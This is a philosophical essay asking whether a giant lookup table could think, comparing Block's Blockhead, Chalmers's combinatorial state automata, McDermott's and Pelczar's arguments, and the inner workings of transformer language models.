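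Davies himself thought that networks of this general type would fail the third condition. A network represents a word by a pattern of activations, the internal numbers it computes for a particular input. The pattern for "coffee" may differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs may have no exact property in common. Budding replies that they don't need a shared property. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, and this similarity may be enough for the same mechanism to process them.

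Budding cites as evidence a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They first disrupted the model's activations so that it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them bit by bit to see which ones brought the answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers. They then edited the weights in one of these layers to make the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The model mostly gave the new answer when they reworded the question, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same.

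Budding calls this compelling but preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge. Some edits didn't carry over to other wordings, and some affected unrelated facts, perhaps because the same parts of a network take part in many processes. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that editing other places in the network worked about as well as editing the place where a fact seemed to be stored. Finding that place may therefore not reveal which component is the shared cause.

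Even if the evidence holds up, it supports only the claim about a shared cause. Meng and colleagues describe the layers they edited as pairing keys with values, so that "Space Needle", for example, calls up stored properties such as its location. This is a kind of lookup, although it differs from Block's table because one stored fact can help answer many questions. The experiment doesn't show that the model combines such facts or uses one to work out another.

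### Component structure

The last version requires a system's total state to have parts that affect one another. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, makes this exact. An ordinary finite-state automaton is an abstract machine that is in one undivided state at a time. Its rule says which state and output follow from each combination of state and input. Chalmers's combinatorial state automaton instead has a state with *n* parts, written [*S*¹, …, *S*ⁿ], and each part can take a limited number of values. If the input is [*I*¹, …, *I*ᵏ], the next value of part *j* is

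*S*ʲ(next) = *f*ⱼ(*S*¹, …, *S*ⁿ, *I*¹, …, *I*ᵏ).

Each part of the state has one such function, and each part of the output has a similar one. A part may depend on all the others or only on a few neighbours.

Chalmers introduced these automata to answer the claim that even a rock carries out every computation, so he also sets conditions for a physical system to implement one. Each part of the automaton's state must correspond to a separate region of the system, and the system's physical states must cause one another as the rule specifies. This must hold for every transition in the rule, including those that never occur, so going through the right sequence once isn't enough.

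The adder implements a simple automaton of this kind. Call the value on the tens wheel *T*, the value on the units wheel *U*, and the new digit *D*. The rule is:

- *U*(next) = *U* + *D* if that is less than 10, and *U* + *D* − 10 otherwise.
- *T*(next) = *T* if *U* + *D* is less than 10, and *T* + 1 otherwise.

In an adder with a tens wheel and a units wheel, adding 3 to a running sum of 9, or [0, 9], gives [1, 2], which is 12. The influence goes only from the units wheel to the tens wheel, so the adder would fail a stricter version of the criterion that required influence in both directions.

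The tree needs only one part, which keeps track of the active node. We could build it with two parts, one storing the first digit and the other storing the second, but neither would affect the other. The flat table has no state between input and output to divide into parts.

The adder would also lose its component structure if we replaced its two wheels with one large wheel numbered from 0 to 27. The running sums would stay the same, and "4, 5" and "3, 6" would still lead to the same state, but there would be no second wheel to affect or combine with. As Chalmers notes, a finite-state automaton can simulate any finite combinatorial one, so requiring separate parts adds a constraint on how the physical system works.

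In *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, Brown (2012) objects that these automata can carry out any computation in a single step. Each part's rule can be as complicated as we like, so the automaton doesn't have to compute intermediate results. We could write a rule that goes straight from three digits to their total, which would be the flat table again. The criterion therefore needs a limit on how much each part can do in one step. Chalmers allows rules that make each part depend on only a few neighbours, but his definition doesn't require them.

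### How the machines compare

The table gives the results for the machines as first described, with two wheels in the adder and no extra memory in the tree.

| Version of the criterion | Flat table | Tree | Adder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence over time | No | Only in which node is active | Yes |
| Joint production | No | No | Yes |
| Shared cause | No | Only for sums that begin with the same digits | Yes |
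| Component structure | No | No | Yes, in one direction |

A defender of the tree could object to its results by grouping its 100 nodes according to the sum of their digits. This would give 19 groups, one for each running sum, including a group of the ten nodes whose digits add up to 9. We could then say that the tree is "in state 9" whenever any node in that group is active. According to a theorem Chalmers mentions, any two finite-state automata with the same input-output behavior also implement a simpler automaton in common, so such groupings are generally available.

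The grouping correctly describes what the tree will do, but it doesn't give the ten nodes a shared cause. If we erase one of them, the other nine work as before. We also have to know how to add to group the nodes, whereas the adder's wheels reach 9 without anyone sorting the cases.

### Why the adder does not think

The adder passes all four tests, yet it plainly doesn't think. So having the right interactions isn't sufficient for thinking, though it may be necessary.

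Evans's work on language supports the same conclusion for people. He thought that tacit knowledge of a rule could explain a speaker's grasp of many sentences without being a belief. A belief can serve any number of projects. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* quotes a passage in which the philosopher Crispin Wright compares a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick with a person who believes that a substance is poisonous. The rat only avoids the food. The person may also keep the poison away from her family, or take a little more of it each day to build up resistance. Tacit knowledge of a rule of language is more like the rat's state, because the speaker uses it only to speak and understand. The adder's 9 is narrower still, since it only helps to produce a total.

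The 9 may even represent the sum of the first two digits. According to Yetman, an inner state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it makes the system's behaviour reliable across varied conditions, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. The running sum arguably meets all four conditions. But Yetman leaves open whether states that represent things in this sense are beliefs or thoughts, and the adder shows why that is a separate question.

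Functionalists would therefore add that some of the states must play the roles of beliefs and desires. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson also require the right connections with the world outside. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, they explain this with a version of John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a book of instructions. In their view, the man and the book together don't understand the Chinese word for "book", because they can respond to the word but not to a book. If the instructions instead controlled a robot that could see and handle books as a Chinese speaker does, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think the whole system would understand. Not all functionalists accept this requirement, and it would exclude some machines whose inner states interact in very complicated ways. Neither requirement concerns what the states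 are made of, so functionalists would have to accept that a machine built entirely from number wheels could think if its states played the right roles.

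## Does a physical lookup table already have interacting states?

A lookup table written on paper is a list or a branching diagram. It can't answer anyone until somebody builds it into a machine, and the parts of a machine act on one another. So a defender of the table can reply that it already has the interacting inner states that functionalists ask for. McDermott and Pelczar go further and argue that the table may have a mind.

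### The parts of a working table

Any table that converses needs a record of the conversation so far, a mechanism that compares the record with the stored entries, a pointer that marks a place in the store, and a device that types the reply. Suppose the judge in the conversation about the weather types "Yes, I lied." The new words change the record. The comparison mechanism goes through the entries until one matches, and the match sets the pointer. The pointer's position determines which reply the device types. In a tree-searcher, the pointer largely replaces the record, because its position already depends on every earlier remark.

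A convincing table also needs a clock. McDermott imagines a judge who asks Aunt Bertha for 347 + 702 and then asks her to divide 40,803 by 203. She would take longer over the division, so the judge could detect a machine that always answered at the same speed. Each entry must therefore include a time for every character of the reply. The machine pauses before typing "201" without doing any arithmetic.

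McDermott also describes a tree that takes in the judge's remarks one character at a time. Each character of "It's so sunny today" moves the machine to a new node. The machine types nothing until the remark is over, so it goes through about twenty states between the start of the remark and its reply.

Some of a physical table's inner states therefore interact, as they would in the digit tree with an added memory. A match moves the pointer, and the pointer's new position determines which entries the machine compares with the next remark.

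But these are not the interactions functionalists have in mind. When the record contains "Yes, I lied", it only selects the entry with the same letters, so it doesn't play the role of a belief that the judge lied. The same parts would work just as well with a tree of chess moves or gibberish. In the library example, by contrast, the beliefs themselves interact.

McDermott agrees that the searching parts are the wrong place to look for a mind, but draws a different conclusion. He accuses Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson of "misplaced anthropomorphism" when they compare Blockhead to a person who looks up square roots. They pick one part of the machine, the searcher, and ask what a person doing that job would understand. Ordinary computers also look up each instruction to carry it out, but we can't infer from this what the program as a whole can do. If the table has Aunt Bertha's beliefs, McDermott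 thinks, they belong to the whole system. It might remember being asked three arithmetic problems, but it would never remember looking up the answers, just as people don't remember signals passing between parts of their brains.

### One diagram for two kinds of machine

McDermott's first argument is about what the tree diagram leaves open. He treats the tree as a finite-state automaton and writes its rule as

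*T*: *S* × *I* → *S* × *O*,

where *S* is the set of states, *I* the possible inputs and *O* the possible outputs. In Block's tree, no state ever occurs twice.

McDermott lets the judge type up to 85 words, mostly from a list of the 10,000 most common, and estimates that this allows about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ different remarks. He estimates that the tree for fifty exchanges has about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes, although his figures multiply to roughly 10¹⁸³⁵⁰. Block's estimate was much lower because he counted only sensible sentences of twenty words.

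Recording which node is active takes little memory. Each extra bit doubles the number of nodes that a label can distinguish, so *N* nodes need log₂ *N* bits. For 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes, McDermott gives a figure of about 50,000 bits, but the exact logarithm is closer to 58,000, or about seven kilobytes. The difficulty is getting from one label to the next. If the rule for doing this has no pattern, the circuitry it needs grows exponentially with the number of bits, so the machine is still impossibly large.

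But the rule might have a pattern. The bits could be the memory of a computer that stores facts in logical notation, such as *name(husb, "Herb")* for the name of Aunt Bertha's husband. They could also be the connection strengths of a neural network, which change during the conversation. The computer would work out its next state from its memory. As long as it stored what the judge had typed, it would never be in the same state twice, so its possible states over an hour would form a tree just like Block's.

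The adder shows the same thing on a small scale. Suppose it prints each digit it receives on a paper roll. Its total state after "4, 5" now differs from its total state after "3, 6", because the rolls differ. It has 10 possible states after one digit and 100 after two, like the tree, but its wheels still do the adding.

The diagram shows which state follows which, but not why. McDermott is right that a machine with a tree-shaped diagram could think, and that never repeating a state is not evidence of mindlessness. However, a computer that works out its replies from stored facts is not a lookup table like Block's machine, which finds replies that were already stored. McDermott accepts that Block's machine might still be trivial, and he makes a separate argument about it.

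### Turning Aunt Bertha into a table

The second argument requires a table that nobody wrote. McDermott thinks a table written by people would only pass on their thoughts. He supports this with a series of cases. In the first, an actor pretends to be Aunt Bertha and types replies to the judge. In the next, a huge team of actors prepares one reply to each remark the judge might make next. Then they prepare replies two remarks ahead, then three, and finally for the whole hour. The first case is plainly cheating, and McDermott sees no point in the series where preparing the replies further ahead would make it legitimate.

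He therefore starts with a program, assuming that cognitive science could in principle produce a working computer model of Aunt Bertha with all her mental states, except perhaps conscious experience. He then tries to turn the model into a lookup table through changes that never affect its responses.

One such change is loop unrolling, which programmers use to make code run faster. Consider a program for adding three digits:

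1. Set the total to 0.
2. Read a digit and add it to the total. Do this three times.
3. Print the total.

A compiler, which translates programs into a form a machine can run, can replace the loop in step 2 with three copies of "read a digit and add it to the total". The machine then no longer has to check whether to repeat the instruction.

The compiler can also write a separate version of the rest of the program for each of the first digit's ten possible values. McDermott calls this input anticipation. The compiler does the same for the second and third digits. In the branch for a 4 followed by a 5, the total can only be 9, so the compiler puts in 9 and removes the addition. Doing a program's work in advance like this is called partial evaluation. In the branch for 4, 5 and 3, only the instruction to print 12 remains. Nothing uses the running total any more, so the compiler deletes it. The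 result is 1,000 instructions of the form "if the digits are 4, 5 and 3, print 12", which is the flat table.

McDermott applies the same method to the model of Aunt Bertha. Her program is a loop that reads a remark, reacts to it using a knowledge base, updates the knowledge base and starts again. At first the knowledge base contains facts such as her husband's name. If the judge says that his name is Pradeep, the program adds that. The conversion then goes as follows:

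1. Add a countdown that subtracts the time each exchange takes, so that the loop must end within an hour.
2. Make a separate branch for each remark the judge could type next.
3. In each branch, both the remark and the knowledge base are now fixed. Work out the reply and the new knowledge base, and replace the code for reacting with an instruction to print that reply. If the model needs a random number, choose one now.
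4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next remark, and continue until every branch runs out of time.
5. Rearrange the branches into one long list of instructions, each of which says what to print if the judge has made a particular series of remarks.

McDermott proves that this list corresponds exactly to the lookup table. The intelligent program's replies are the same at every stage, and he sees no plausible point at which it could have lost its mental states. He concludes that if the model had a mind, the table does too, and that the table differs from the model mainly in having a very short life.

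### What the conversion removes

The conversion keeps every input and output and the order of the total states. Wherever the model would have moved from one knowledge base to the next, the table moves from one entry to another. Loop unrolling by itself also keeps the parts of each state. The unrolled program still adds each digit to a running total.

The parts disappear in step 3. Before that step, the model has one stored fact about Herb's name. If we changed it to Frank, the model would say "Frank" however the judge asked about her husband. The fact can also combine with others. If Pradeep asked whether his name began with the same letter as her husband's, the model would need both names to answer no. In the finished table, that "no" is one stored reply and "Herb" occurs in a vast number of others. Changing one reply has no effect on the rest. McDermott writes that once the table contains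 every effect that a piece of information could have on the conversation, "there is no longer any need for the knowledge base".

This answers his question fairly precisely. For each exchange, the stored facts stop interacting when the compiler replaces the code for reacting with a fixed reply. The behaviour stays the same, but that doesn't show that the mind stays too unless behaviour is enough for a mind, and Block's example was meant to test whether it is.

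McDermott considers the objection that only dispositions to behave are left. He replies that the usual case against behaviourism fails here because only finitely many things can happen in an hour-long test. A behaviourist could therefore finish listing the behaviour that goes with a belief, although the list would be unimaginably long. But being able to write down everything Aunt Bertha would say if she believed her husband was called Herb doesn't show that having the belief is nothing more than being disposed to say those things.

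When it builds the table, the compiler has a fixed remark and a fixed knowledge base, and it can find the reply only by doing, in some form, what the model would have done. It does this for every possible conversation. If running the model is enough for thought, a lot of thinking may happen during the conversion, and the table stores the results. McDermott calls the conversion mindless. Each of its rules is mindless, but on his view a mind can consist of mindless steps, so this doesn't show that the process as a whole involves no thinking.

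This is awkward for McDermott's argument about the actors. If a recording of actors only passes on their thoughts, a table made by running the model in advance also looks like a recording. He could answer that the table at least records Aunt Bertha's own model rather than outsiders, but replaying a computation is still not the same as running it again.

### Pelczar's spreadsheets and the demon

Pelczar replies directly to Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, without assuming that the table was once a working model. In his version of Blockhead, surgeons replace a person's brain with a computer that has a radio link to the body and runs an enormous workbook of spreadsheets. When signals arrive from the eyes, ears and skin, the computer finds them in the first column of the open sheet, sends the body the signals listed next to them in the second column, and then opens the sheet whose number is in the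 third. Pelczar notes that with only one sheet, the body would always respond the same way to the same input and could never learn.

Which sheet is open depends on which sheets were open before and what inputs arrived. Pelczar concludes that Blockhead's later dispositions depend on its earlier states. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson accept this, but say that the past affects only which sheet is open, not what is on it. Pelczar answers that the only real difference between Blockhead and a human brain is then that Blockhead's possible dispositions are all written down in advance, and he asks why that should matter.

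Pelczar imagines a demon who, before a person is born, writes down in a notebook every set of dispositions that the person's brain could ever have. This would obviously not stop the person from thinking. The notebook has no effect on the brain in this case, so Pelczar describes a second case in which it does. No brain state can bring about the next, and at each moment the demon puts the brain into a state described in the notebook, choosing the page according to the brain's earlier states and its present input. Pelczar says that the person would still have the same beliefs and desires. He adds that many early modern philosophers thought God brings about all changes over time in this way, and that their view, even if false, was not self-refuting.

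The first notebook shows that the mere existence of an advance record does not rule out thinking. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson can agree, since they hold that there is a complete account of how each of us would respond to anything. The second notebook is a stronger challenge because its record helps to control the brain.

How the demon chooses a page matters here. He might examine all the parts of the brain's present state and apply the laws that ordinary brains follow. The parts would then still jointly determine what happens next, acting through the demon, and it is easy to agree that the person thinks. Or he might look only at the present page number and the input, and turn to the page listed for them. The same pages would come up, but the brain would only display the results of a lookup, and it is much less obvious that the person thinks. Pelczar's description fits both cases.

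Pelczar also argues that Blockhead can reason. Suppose someone believes that the rooster is crowing, and that if the rooster is crowing, the sun is about to rise. If she infers that the sun is about to rise, this belief must depend on the other two. Otherwise she has only had three thoughts in a row. Pelczar says Blockhead's dispositions depend on one another in the same way. On one account of inference he considers, inferring the third belief from the first two means that she has the third in all similar situations where she has the first two.

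Blockhead could meet that condition, because the sheets that would have it assert the two premises would also have it assert the conclusion. But the entries for the premises do not produce the entry for the conclusion. If we rewrote a sheet so that Blockhead denied that the rooster was crowing, its answer about the sun would stay the same until we rewrote that answer too. Pelczar allows that a better theory of inference might require states deeper than dispositions, and suggests that beliefs could then be states of the whole brain. But the state of Blockhead as a whole is little more than which sheet is open, so it doesn't provide three separate beliefs that could depend on one another.

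### Putnam's rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a more general problem for any attempt to say what a machine's inner states are doing. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary physical object, even a rock, implements every finite-state automaton. If this is true, and implementing the right automaton is enough to have a mind, then a rock has a mind.

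Chalmers explains the argument with Putnam's example, which compares a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 with an automaton that has no inputs and alternates between states A and B. Outside influences such as radiation and gravity keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If we call its states in the seven successive minutes *s*₁ to *s*₇, we can define "A" as being in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and "B" as being in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton requires. We could group the states differently to match any other automaton without inputs.

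Chalmers objects that the rock only happens to go through this sequence. To implement an automaton, a system must be one that would go from state A to state B whenever it was in A, however it got there. If something had disturbed the rock at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that belonged to neither group. The system must also be one that would make the automaton's other transitions if they came up. A videotape of someone's life might go through the right sequence of states, but it couldn't have gone through any other.

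This excludes the rock as Putnam describes it, but Chalmers shows that the requirement is easy to meet if the automaton has no inputs. A system needs only a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The dial's other settings provide for the automaton's states that don't come up. Chalmers therefore turns to automata with inputs, since a thinker has to be able to respond differently to different events.

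For an automaton with inputs and outputs, Putnam claimed only that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements it. He concluded that functionalism, if true, "would imply behaviorism". Chalmers answers that such a system might still respond wrongly to inputs it didn't receive. But he finds this easy to fix too. If a system behaves correctly for all possible inputs, and has a dial and a memory that goes into a different state for every sequence of inputs, it implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour.

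Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 in either case. If we add a dial and an input memory to the first machine, it implements the automaton for the second, even though it never tests whether any number is prime.

A lookup tree has a built-in input memory, because each series of remarks leads to a different node. Chalmers concedes that a giant lookup table may therefore implement every automaton with the right behaviour. His only doubt is that the tree ends and has no transitions after that, but he points out that human lives end too. So although counterfactuals can distinguish a rock from a thinker, they can't distinguish Blockhead from a thinker, because Blockhead would give the right answer to every remark the judge might have made.

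Some philosophers also doubt that counterfactuals should matter. Chalmers mentions Tim Maudlin, who asks whether blocking a connection in an inactive part of a system could change its conscious experience, when the block changes only what would have happened in other circumstances. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, that over a limited time every open system goes through the states that an automaton goes through on a particular run. If this is right, a criterion for thinking needs more than the order of total states, even for a single conversation.

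### Chalmers's answer and its limits

Chalmers answers the problem by requiring the system's state to have separate parts, as in his combinatorial automata. For the model of Aunt Bertha, one physical region might store her husband's name and another the judge's name. We could then change "Herb" to "Frank" in the first region and leave "Pradeep" in the second. The machine would have to continue as the model would with those two names. An ordinary lookup tree can't do this, because it has only one pointer, and moving the pointer may change any number of answers.

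A defender of the tree might define "storing the name Herb" as being at any node where the machine would call the husband Herb. Chalmers rules this out by requiring a distinct region for each part. He shows that without some such condition, any system that implements an ordinary automaton would also implement the corresponding automaton with parts.

Yet Chalmers also finds a way to satisfy his definition without the right kind of structure. Suppose an automaton has three parts. We could build a system with three regions and, at each step, write into every region a copy of what was in all three, followed by the latest input. Each region then has enough information for us to read off whatever value the automaton needs next. The system triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size.

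Chalmers concludes from this that no realistic system could implement a complex automaton this way. His reply answers worries about rocks well, but it works poorly against Blockhead, which is also too big to exist. Block asks us to ignore Blockhead's size, as do Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, because they are testing a concept. If we ignore size, we should also consider a Blockhead that keeps these ever-growing copies and has a stored output for every combination of them. It would meet Chalmers's definition but still look up its replies.

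Chalmers thinks such systems should not count, and admits his definition needs another condition. He suggests requiring either a uniform mechanism behind each transition, instead of a long list of unrelated cases, or that each part be causally relevant to what the system does. He does not work out either suggestion. Sprevak (2012) argues in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* that the account still fails to block arguments like Putnam's.

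A uniform mechanism is close to what Davies meant by a shared cause, and the adder has one. In the Blockhead with the copies, the cases share only the fact that an observer grouped them together.

### What each side has to concede

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson can't object simply that a lookup table lacks interacting inner states, because a physically built table has them, and what it does next depends on what has already happened to it. It may also go through total states in the same order as a thinker. Their objection has to be that the table lacks separate states that play the roles of different beliefs and affect one another. To make this precise, they would need something like the condition that Chalmers leaves unfinished.

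Defenders of the table have to accept that it lacks this structure of interacting states. McDermott's conversion removes it, and nothing in Pelczar's workbook replaces it. They can still say that the table thinks, but they must argue that the right dispositions are enough for thinking, whatever produces them. Pelczar argues for this on separate grounds.

Critics of the table must also accept borderline cases, in which a system looks up some of its answers and thinks about others. Suppose the compiler stops halfway through the conversion of Aunt Bertha. Her first 25 replies are stored, but each branch still has a complete knowledge base, which the program uses to work out the other 25. Most of us also mix the two methods when we remember that 7 × 8 is 56 but have to work out 17 × 8.

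## What happens inside a transformer between the prompt and the next word?

A language model could be a mixture like Aunt Bertha's half-converted program. Unlike that program, language models exist, and researchers can read every number inside them. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a type of neural network that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in a text and gives a probability for each token that might come next. Each run is called a forward pass.

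### One forward pass

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the example prompt "Thanks for all the". A well-trained model should give "fish" a high probability, since *So Long, and Thanks for All the Fish* is a well-known novel.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It takes the rows for "Thanks", "for", "all" and "the" from a stored matrix that has one row for every token in its vocabulary. In the original transformer, each row had 512 numbers. The model then adds another vector that depends on the token's position in the text. So a forward pass does begin with a table lookup, but this table has one entry per token, while Block's has one per conversation. The vector for "the" does not yet contain any information about the words before it.

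Attention brings that information in. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the need for it with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired." Here "it" refers to the chicken, but if the last word were "wide", "it" would refer to the road. A model that has read only as far as "it" may therefore need information about both the chicken and the road.

In each layer, several attention heads work side by side. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for that position. To update "the", the head compares the query for "the" with the keys of all the tokens so far, including "the" itself. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value the head passes on. For position *i*, the weight on an earlier position *j* and the head's output are

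*α*ᵢⱼ = softmax(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*ₖ), output = Σⱼ *α*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ,

where *d*ₖ is the length of the keys, and softmax turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose the scores for "Thanks", "for", "all" and "the" were 2, 0, 1 and 0. The weights would then be about 0.61, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.08, so most of what reached "the" would come from "Thanks". The layer combines the outputs of all its heads into one vector.

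Next comes the feed-forward block, which works on each position separately:

FFN(*x*) = ReLU(*xW*₁ + *b*₁)*W*₂ + *b*₂.

The first matrix, *W*₁, produces a longer list of numbers (2,048 in the original transformer). ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero. The results are the block's hidden units, and *W*₂ turns them into a vector of the original length.

If *x*ᵢ is the vector at position *i* when it enters a layer, the whole layer does this:

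*u*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + Attention(LN(*x*₁), …, LN(*x*ᵢ))

*h*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ + FFN(LN(*u*ᵢ))

LN stands for layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to keep its numbers in a convenient range. In both equations, the attention or feed-forward block reads from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. The vector *h*ᵢ then becomes the next layer's *x*ᵢ. Models commonly have 12 to 96 layers, and some have more.

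After the last layer, the model uses only the final vector at "the" to predict the next token. It compares this vector with a vector for every token in the vocabulary, often the same vectors it used for the input tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the running vector mainly represents the current token in the early layers and usually represents the next one by the end. To write a longer reply, the model adds the chosen token to the text and runs again.

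As its equations describe it, a forward pass therefore has the component structure that Chalmers requires. After each layer, the model's state has one part for each position, and the next value of each part depends on the parts at that position and before it. As in the adder, influence runs in only one direction. But a physical lookup table also has parts that act on one another, and the equations allow a running vector to serve only as an address for finding a stored answer.

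### How recent models differ

Models from 2025 and 2026 keep the scheme of layers that add to running vectors, but change many of the details. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba describes a model with these departures:

- Only one layer in four uses attention. The other three keep a summary of the text so far, which has a fixed size, and revise it at each token.
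- The remaining attention layers pick out roughly 2,000 earlier tokens that seem most relevant and ignore the rest.
- Each position has four running vectors side by side.
- Each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token. Of the model's 125 billion main parameters (the numbers fixed by training), about 6 billion are active at a time.
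- The second layer also draws on lookup tables that contain another 51 billion parameters.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes a design called Engram, which adds lookup tables to the transformer. Engram takes the last few tokens of the text, converts them into row numbers by a fixed rule, and fetches the vectors stored in those rows. Even short runs of tokens are too numerous to list, as *Memory Grafting* (2026) points out, so different runs sometimes have to share a row. *NGM* (2026) mentions several other recent designs with learned lookup memories.

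Some current language models therefore contain lookup tables in the ordinary sense. The model fetches a vector from the table, rather than a reply, adjusts it to suit the context, and adds it to the running vector. Later layers then work on the result.

The Qwen team also tested how much the tables help. A test model without them scored 66.9% on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and 32.5% on a set of mathematics problems. The scores rose to 71.8% and 37.4% with tables 20 times the size of the vocabulary. When the team enlarged the tables another tenfold, the model predicted text better and its C-Eval score rose to 74.9%, but its mathematics score fell to 35.3%. Apparently, storing more patterns can't replace what the rest of the network contributes to mathematics, though we can't tell from test scores what that is.

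### The same form as a table

In terms of inputs and outputs, a transformer has the same form as a lookup table. Block's tree gives a reply for every series of remarks, and a transformer gives a set of probabilities for every series of tokens. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) shows this by writing a language model as a grid with a row and a column for every text that fits into the model's context window, the longest stretch of text it can process at once.

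Suppose the only tokens are 0 and 1, and the window holds up to three of them. There are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible texts, so the grid has 14 rows and 14 columns. The row for "0" contains the probabilities of moving to "00" and to "01". Every other entry in that row is zero, because the model can only add a token to the end. When the window is full, adding a token drops the oldest one.

Anyone who had the full grid for a real model could use it in place of the model. They would find the row for the conversation so far, draw the next token at random according to its probabilities, and repeat. Except perhaps for its speed, this table would behave exactly like the model, so no one could tell from a conversation which of the two was replying. If one of them thinks and the other doesn't, the difference must be in their internal workings.

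Like the tree and unlike the adder, a transformer represents different histories differently. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, different prompts always produce different vectors at the last token, and that training doesn't change this. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies how to recover the exact input text from a model's final vectors.

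This doesn't make the transformer a lookup tree, since the same is true of the adder with the paper roll. To find out whether a transformer adds, we would have to look for a part or aspect of its vectors that is the same after "4, 5" and "3, 6" and that the rest of the network uses as a 9.

### Is the model too small to be a table?

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. According to Millière and Buckner, large language models have between 10¹⁰ and 10¹² parameters. So no model can store a separate entry for each text of this length, and many models accept far longer texts.

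Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, but the number of sensible ones is still enormous. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of sensible texts of length *K* as roughly *T* × *b*ᴷ⁻¹, where *T* is the size of the vocabulary and *b* is the number of tokens that can sensibly come next. If *b* is only 10, there are about 5 × 10¹⁰³ sensible texts of 100 tokens. To reduce that to a trillion, *b* would have to be less than 1.2, which would leave almost no choice about how to continue a sentence.

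The argument from size is therefore sound, but it rules out only a complete table. A model might still store a compressed collection of patterns and apply them to similar new texts. Yetman illustrates this with a program that translates English words into French by comparing pairs of letters. The program has stored *chaton* as the translation of "kitten". Given the new word "kitty", it outputs *chaton* again because the pairs "ki", "it" and "tt" also occur in "kitten".

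Yetman argues that such a program is no alternative to one with inner representations, because the stored groups of letter pairs themselves represent features of the input. That may be right, but a program can have representations without having states that act on one another. The group for "kitten" is a shared cause because it serves both words, but it leads directly to the answer. Nothing in the program resembles the two beliefs about Sunday and the library that together produce a third.

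Compression isn't evidence against thinking either. The writer Ted Chiang has compared a language model to a blurry JPEG of the web, since JPEG files save space by losing detail. The adder is also a compressed version of the flat table, with two wheels and a rule in place of 1,000 stored answers. Knowing that a model must compress what it has learned doesn't tell us whether it ended up with something like the letter pairs or something like the wheels.

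### Do the layers show that the model works in steps?

With dozens of layers, each using the results of the one before, a transformer looks like a machine that works things out step by step. But a feed-forward block can be a lookup table. Suppose its input has 30 numbers, ten for each of three digits, and for each digit one of the ten is 1 and the others are 0. We can build a hidden unit for the sequence "4, 5, 3" as follows:

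1. Add the three numbers that stand for "the first digit is 4", "the second digit is 5" and "the third digit is 3".
2. Subtract 2.
3. Apply ReLU, so that anything below zero becomes zero.

The unit gives 1 for "4, 5, 3". Any other sequence matches in at most two places, so the unit gives 0. If we connect it to the output with a weight of 12, it supplies the right total for its own sequence and has no effect on the others. A block with 1,000 such units, one for each sequence, reproduces the flat table exactly.

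We could put this block into a 96-layer transformer and set all the weights in the later layers to zero. Those layers would add nothing to the running vector, so the answer would pass through them unchanged. The transformer would have a long series of inner states, but it would still look up its answer in one step.

Networks can also learn to memorise in this way. Millière and Buckner cite experiments by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, who trained many-layered networks on huge sets of randomly labelled examples. The labels followed no principle the networks could have discovered, but the networks still learned them.

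It would be equally hasty to conclude that a transformer can't think because it only multiplies and adds numbers. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the Redescription Fallacy. The same reasoning would imply that a piano can't produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers striking strings. Whether a transformer can think depends on whether its simple operations are organised in a way that carries out the process of thinking.

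### Does the training goal settle the matter?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in existing texts. At each step, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next and slightly adjusts the parameters to make that token more likely. Developers then train chatbots further, for example on people's ratings of their answers.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a model's training goal tells us little about how the model achieves it. Given "4 + 5 + 3 =", a network that has memorised the answer and a network that adds the numbers can both predict "12", and this training step rewards them equally. Some critics infer from the training goal that the model can only have learned which words tend to follow which. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate this view with the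 phrase "The best pet is a". A simple program could count how often "dog" and "cat" follow it in a large body of text, and the critics think a language model does much the same on a vast scale.

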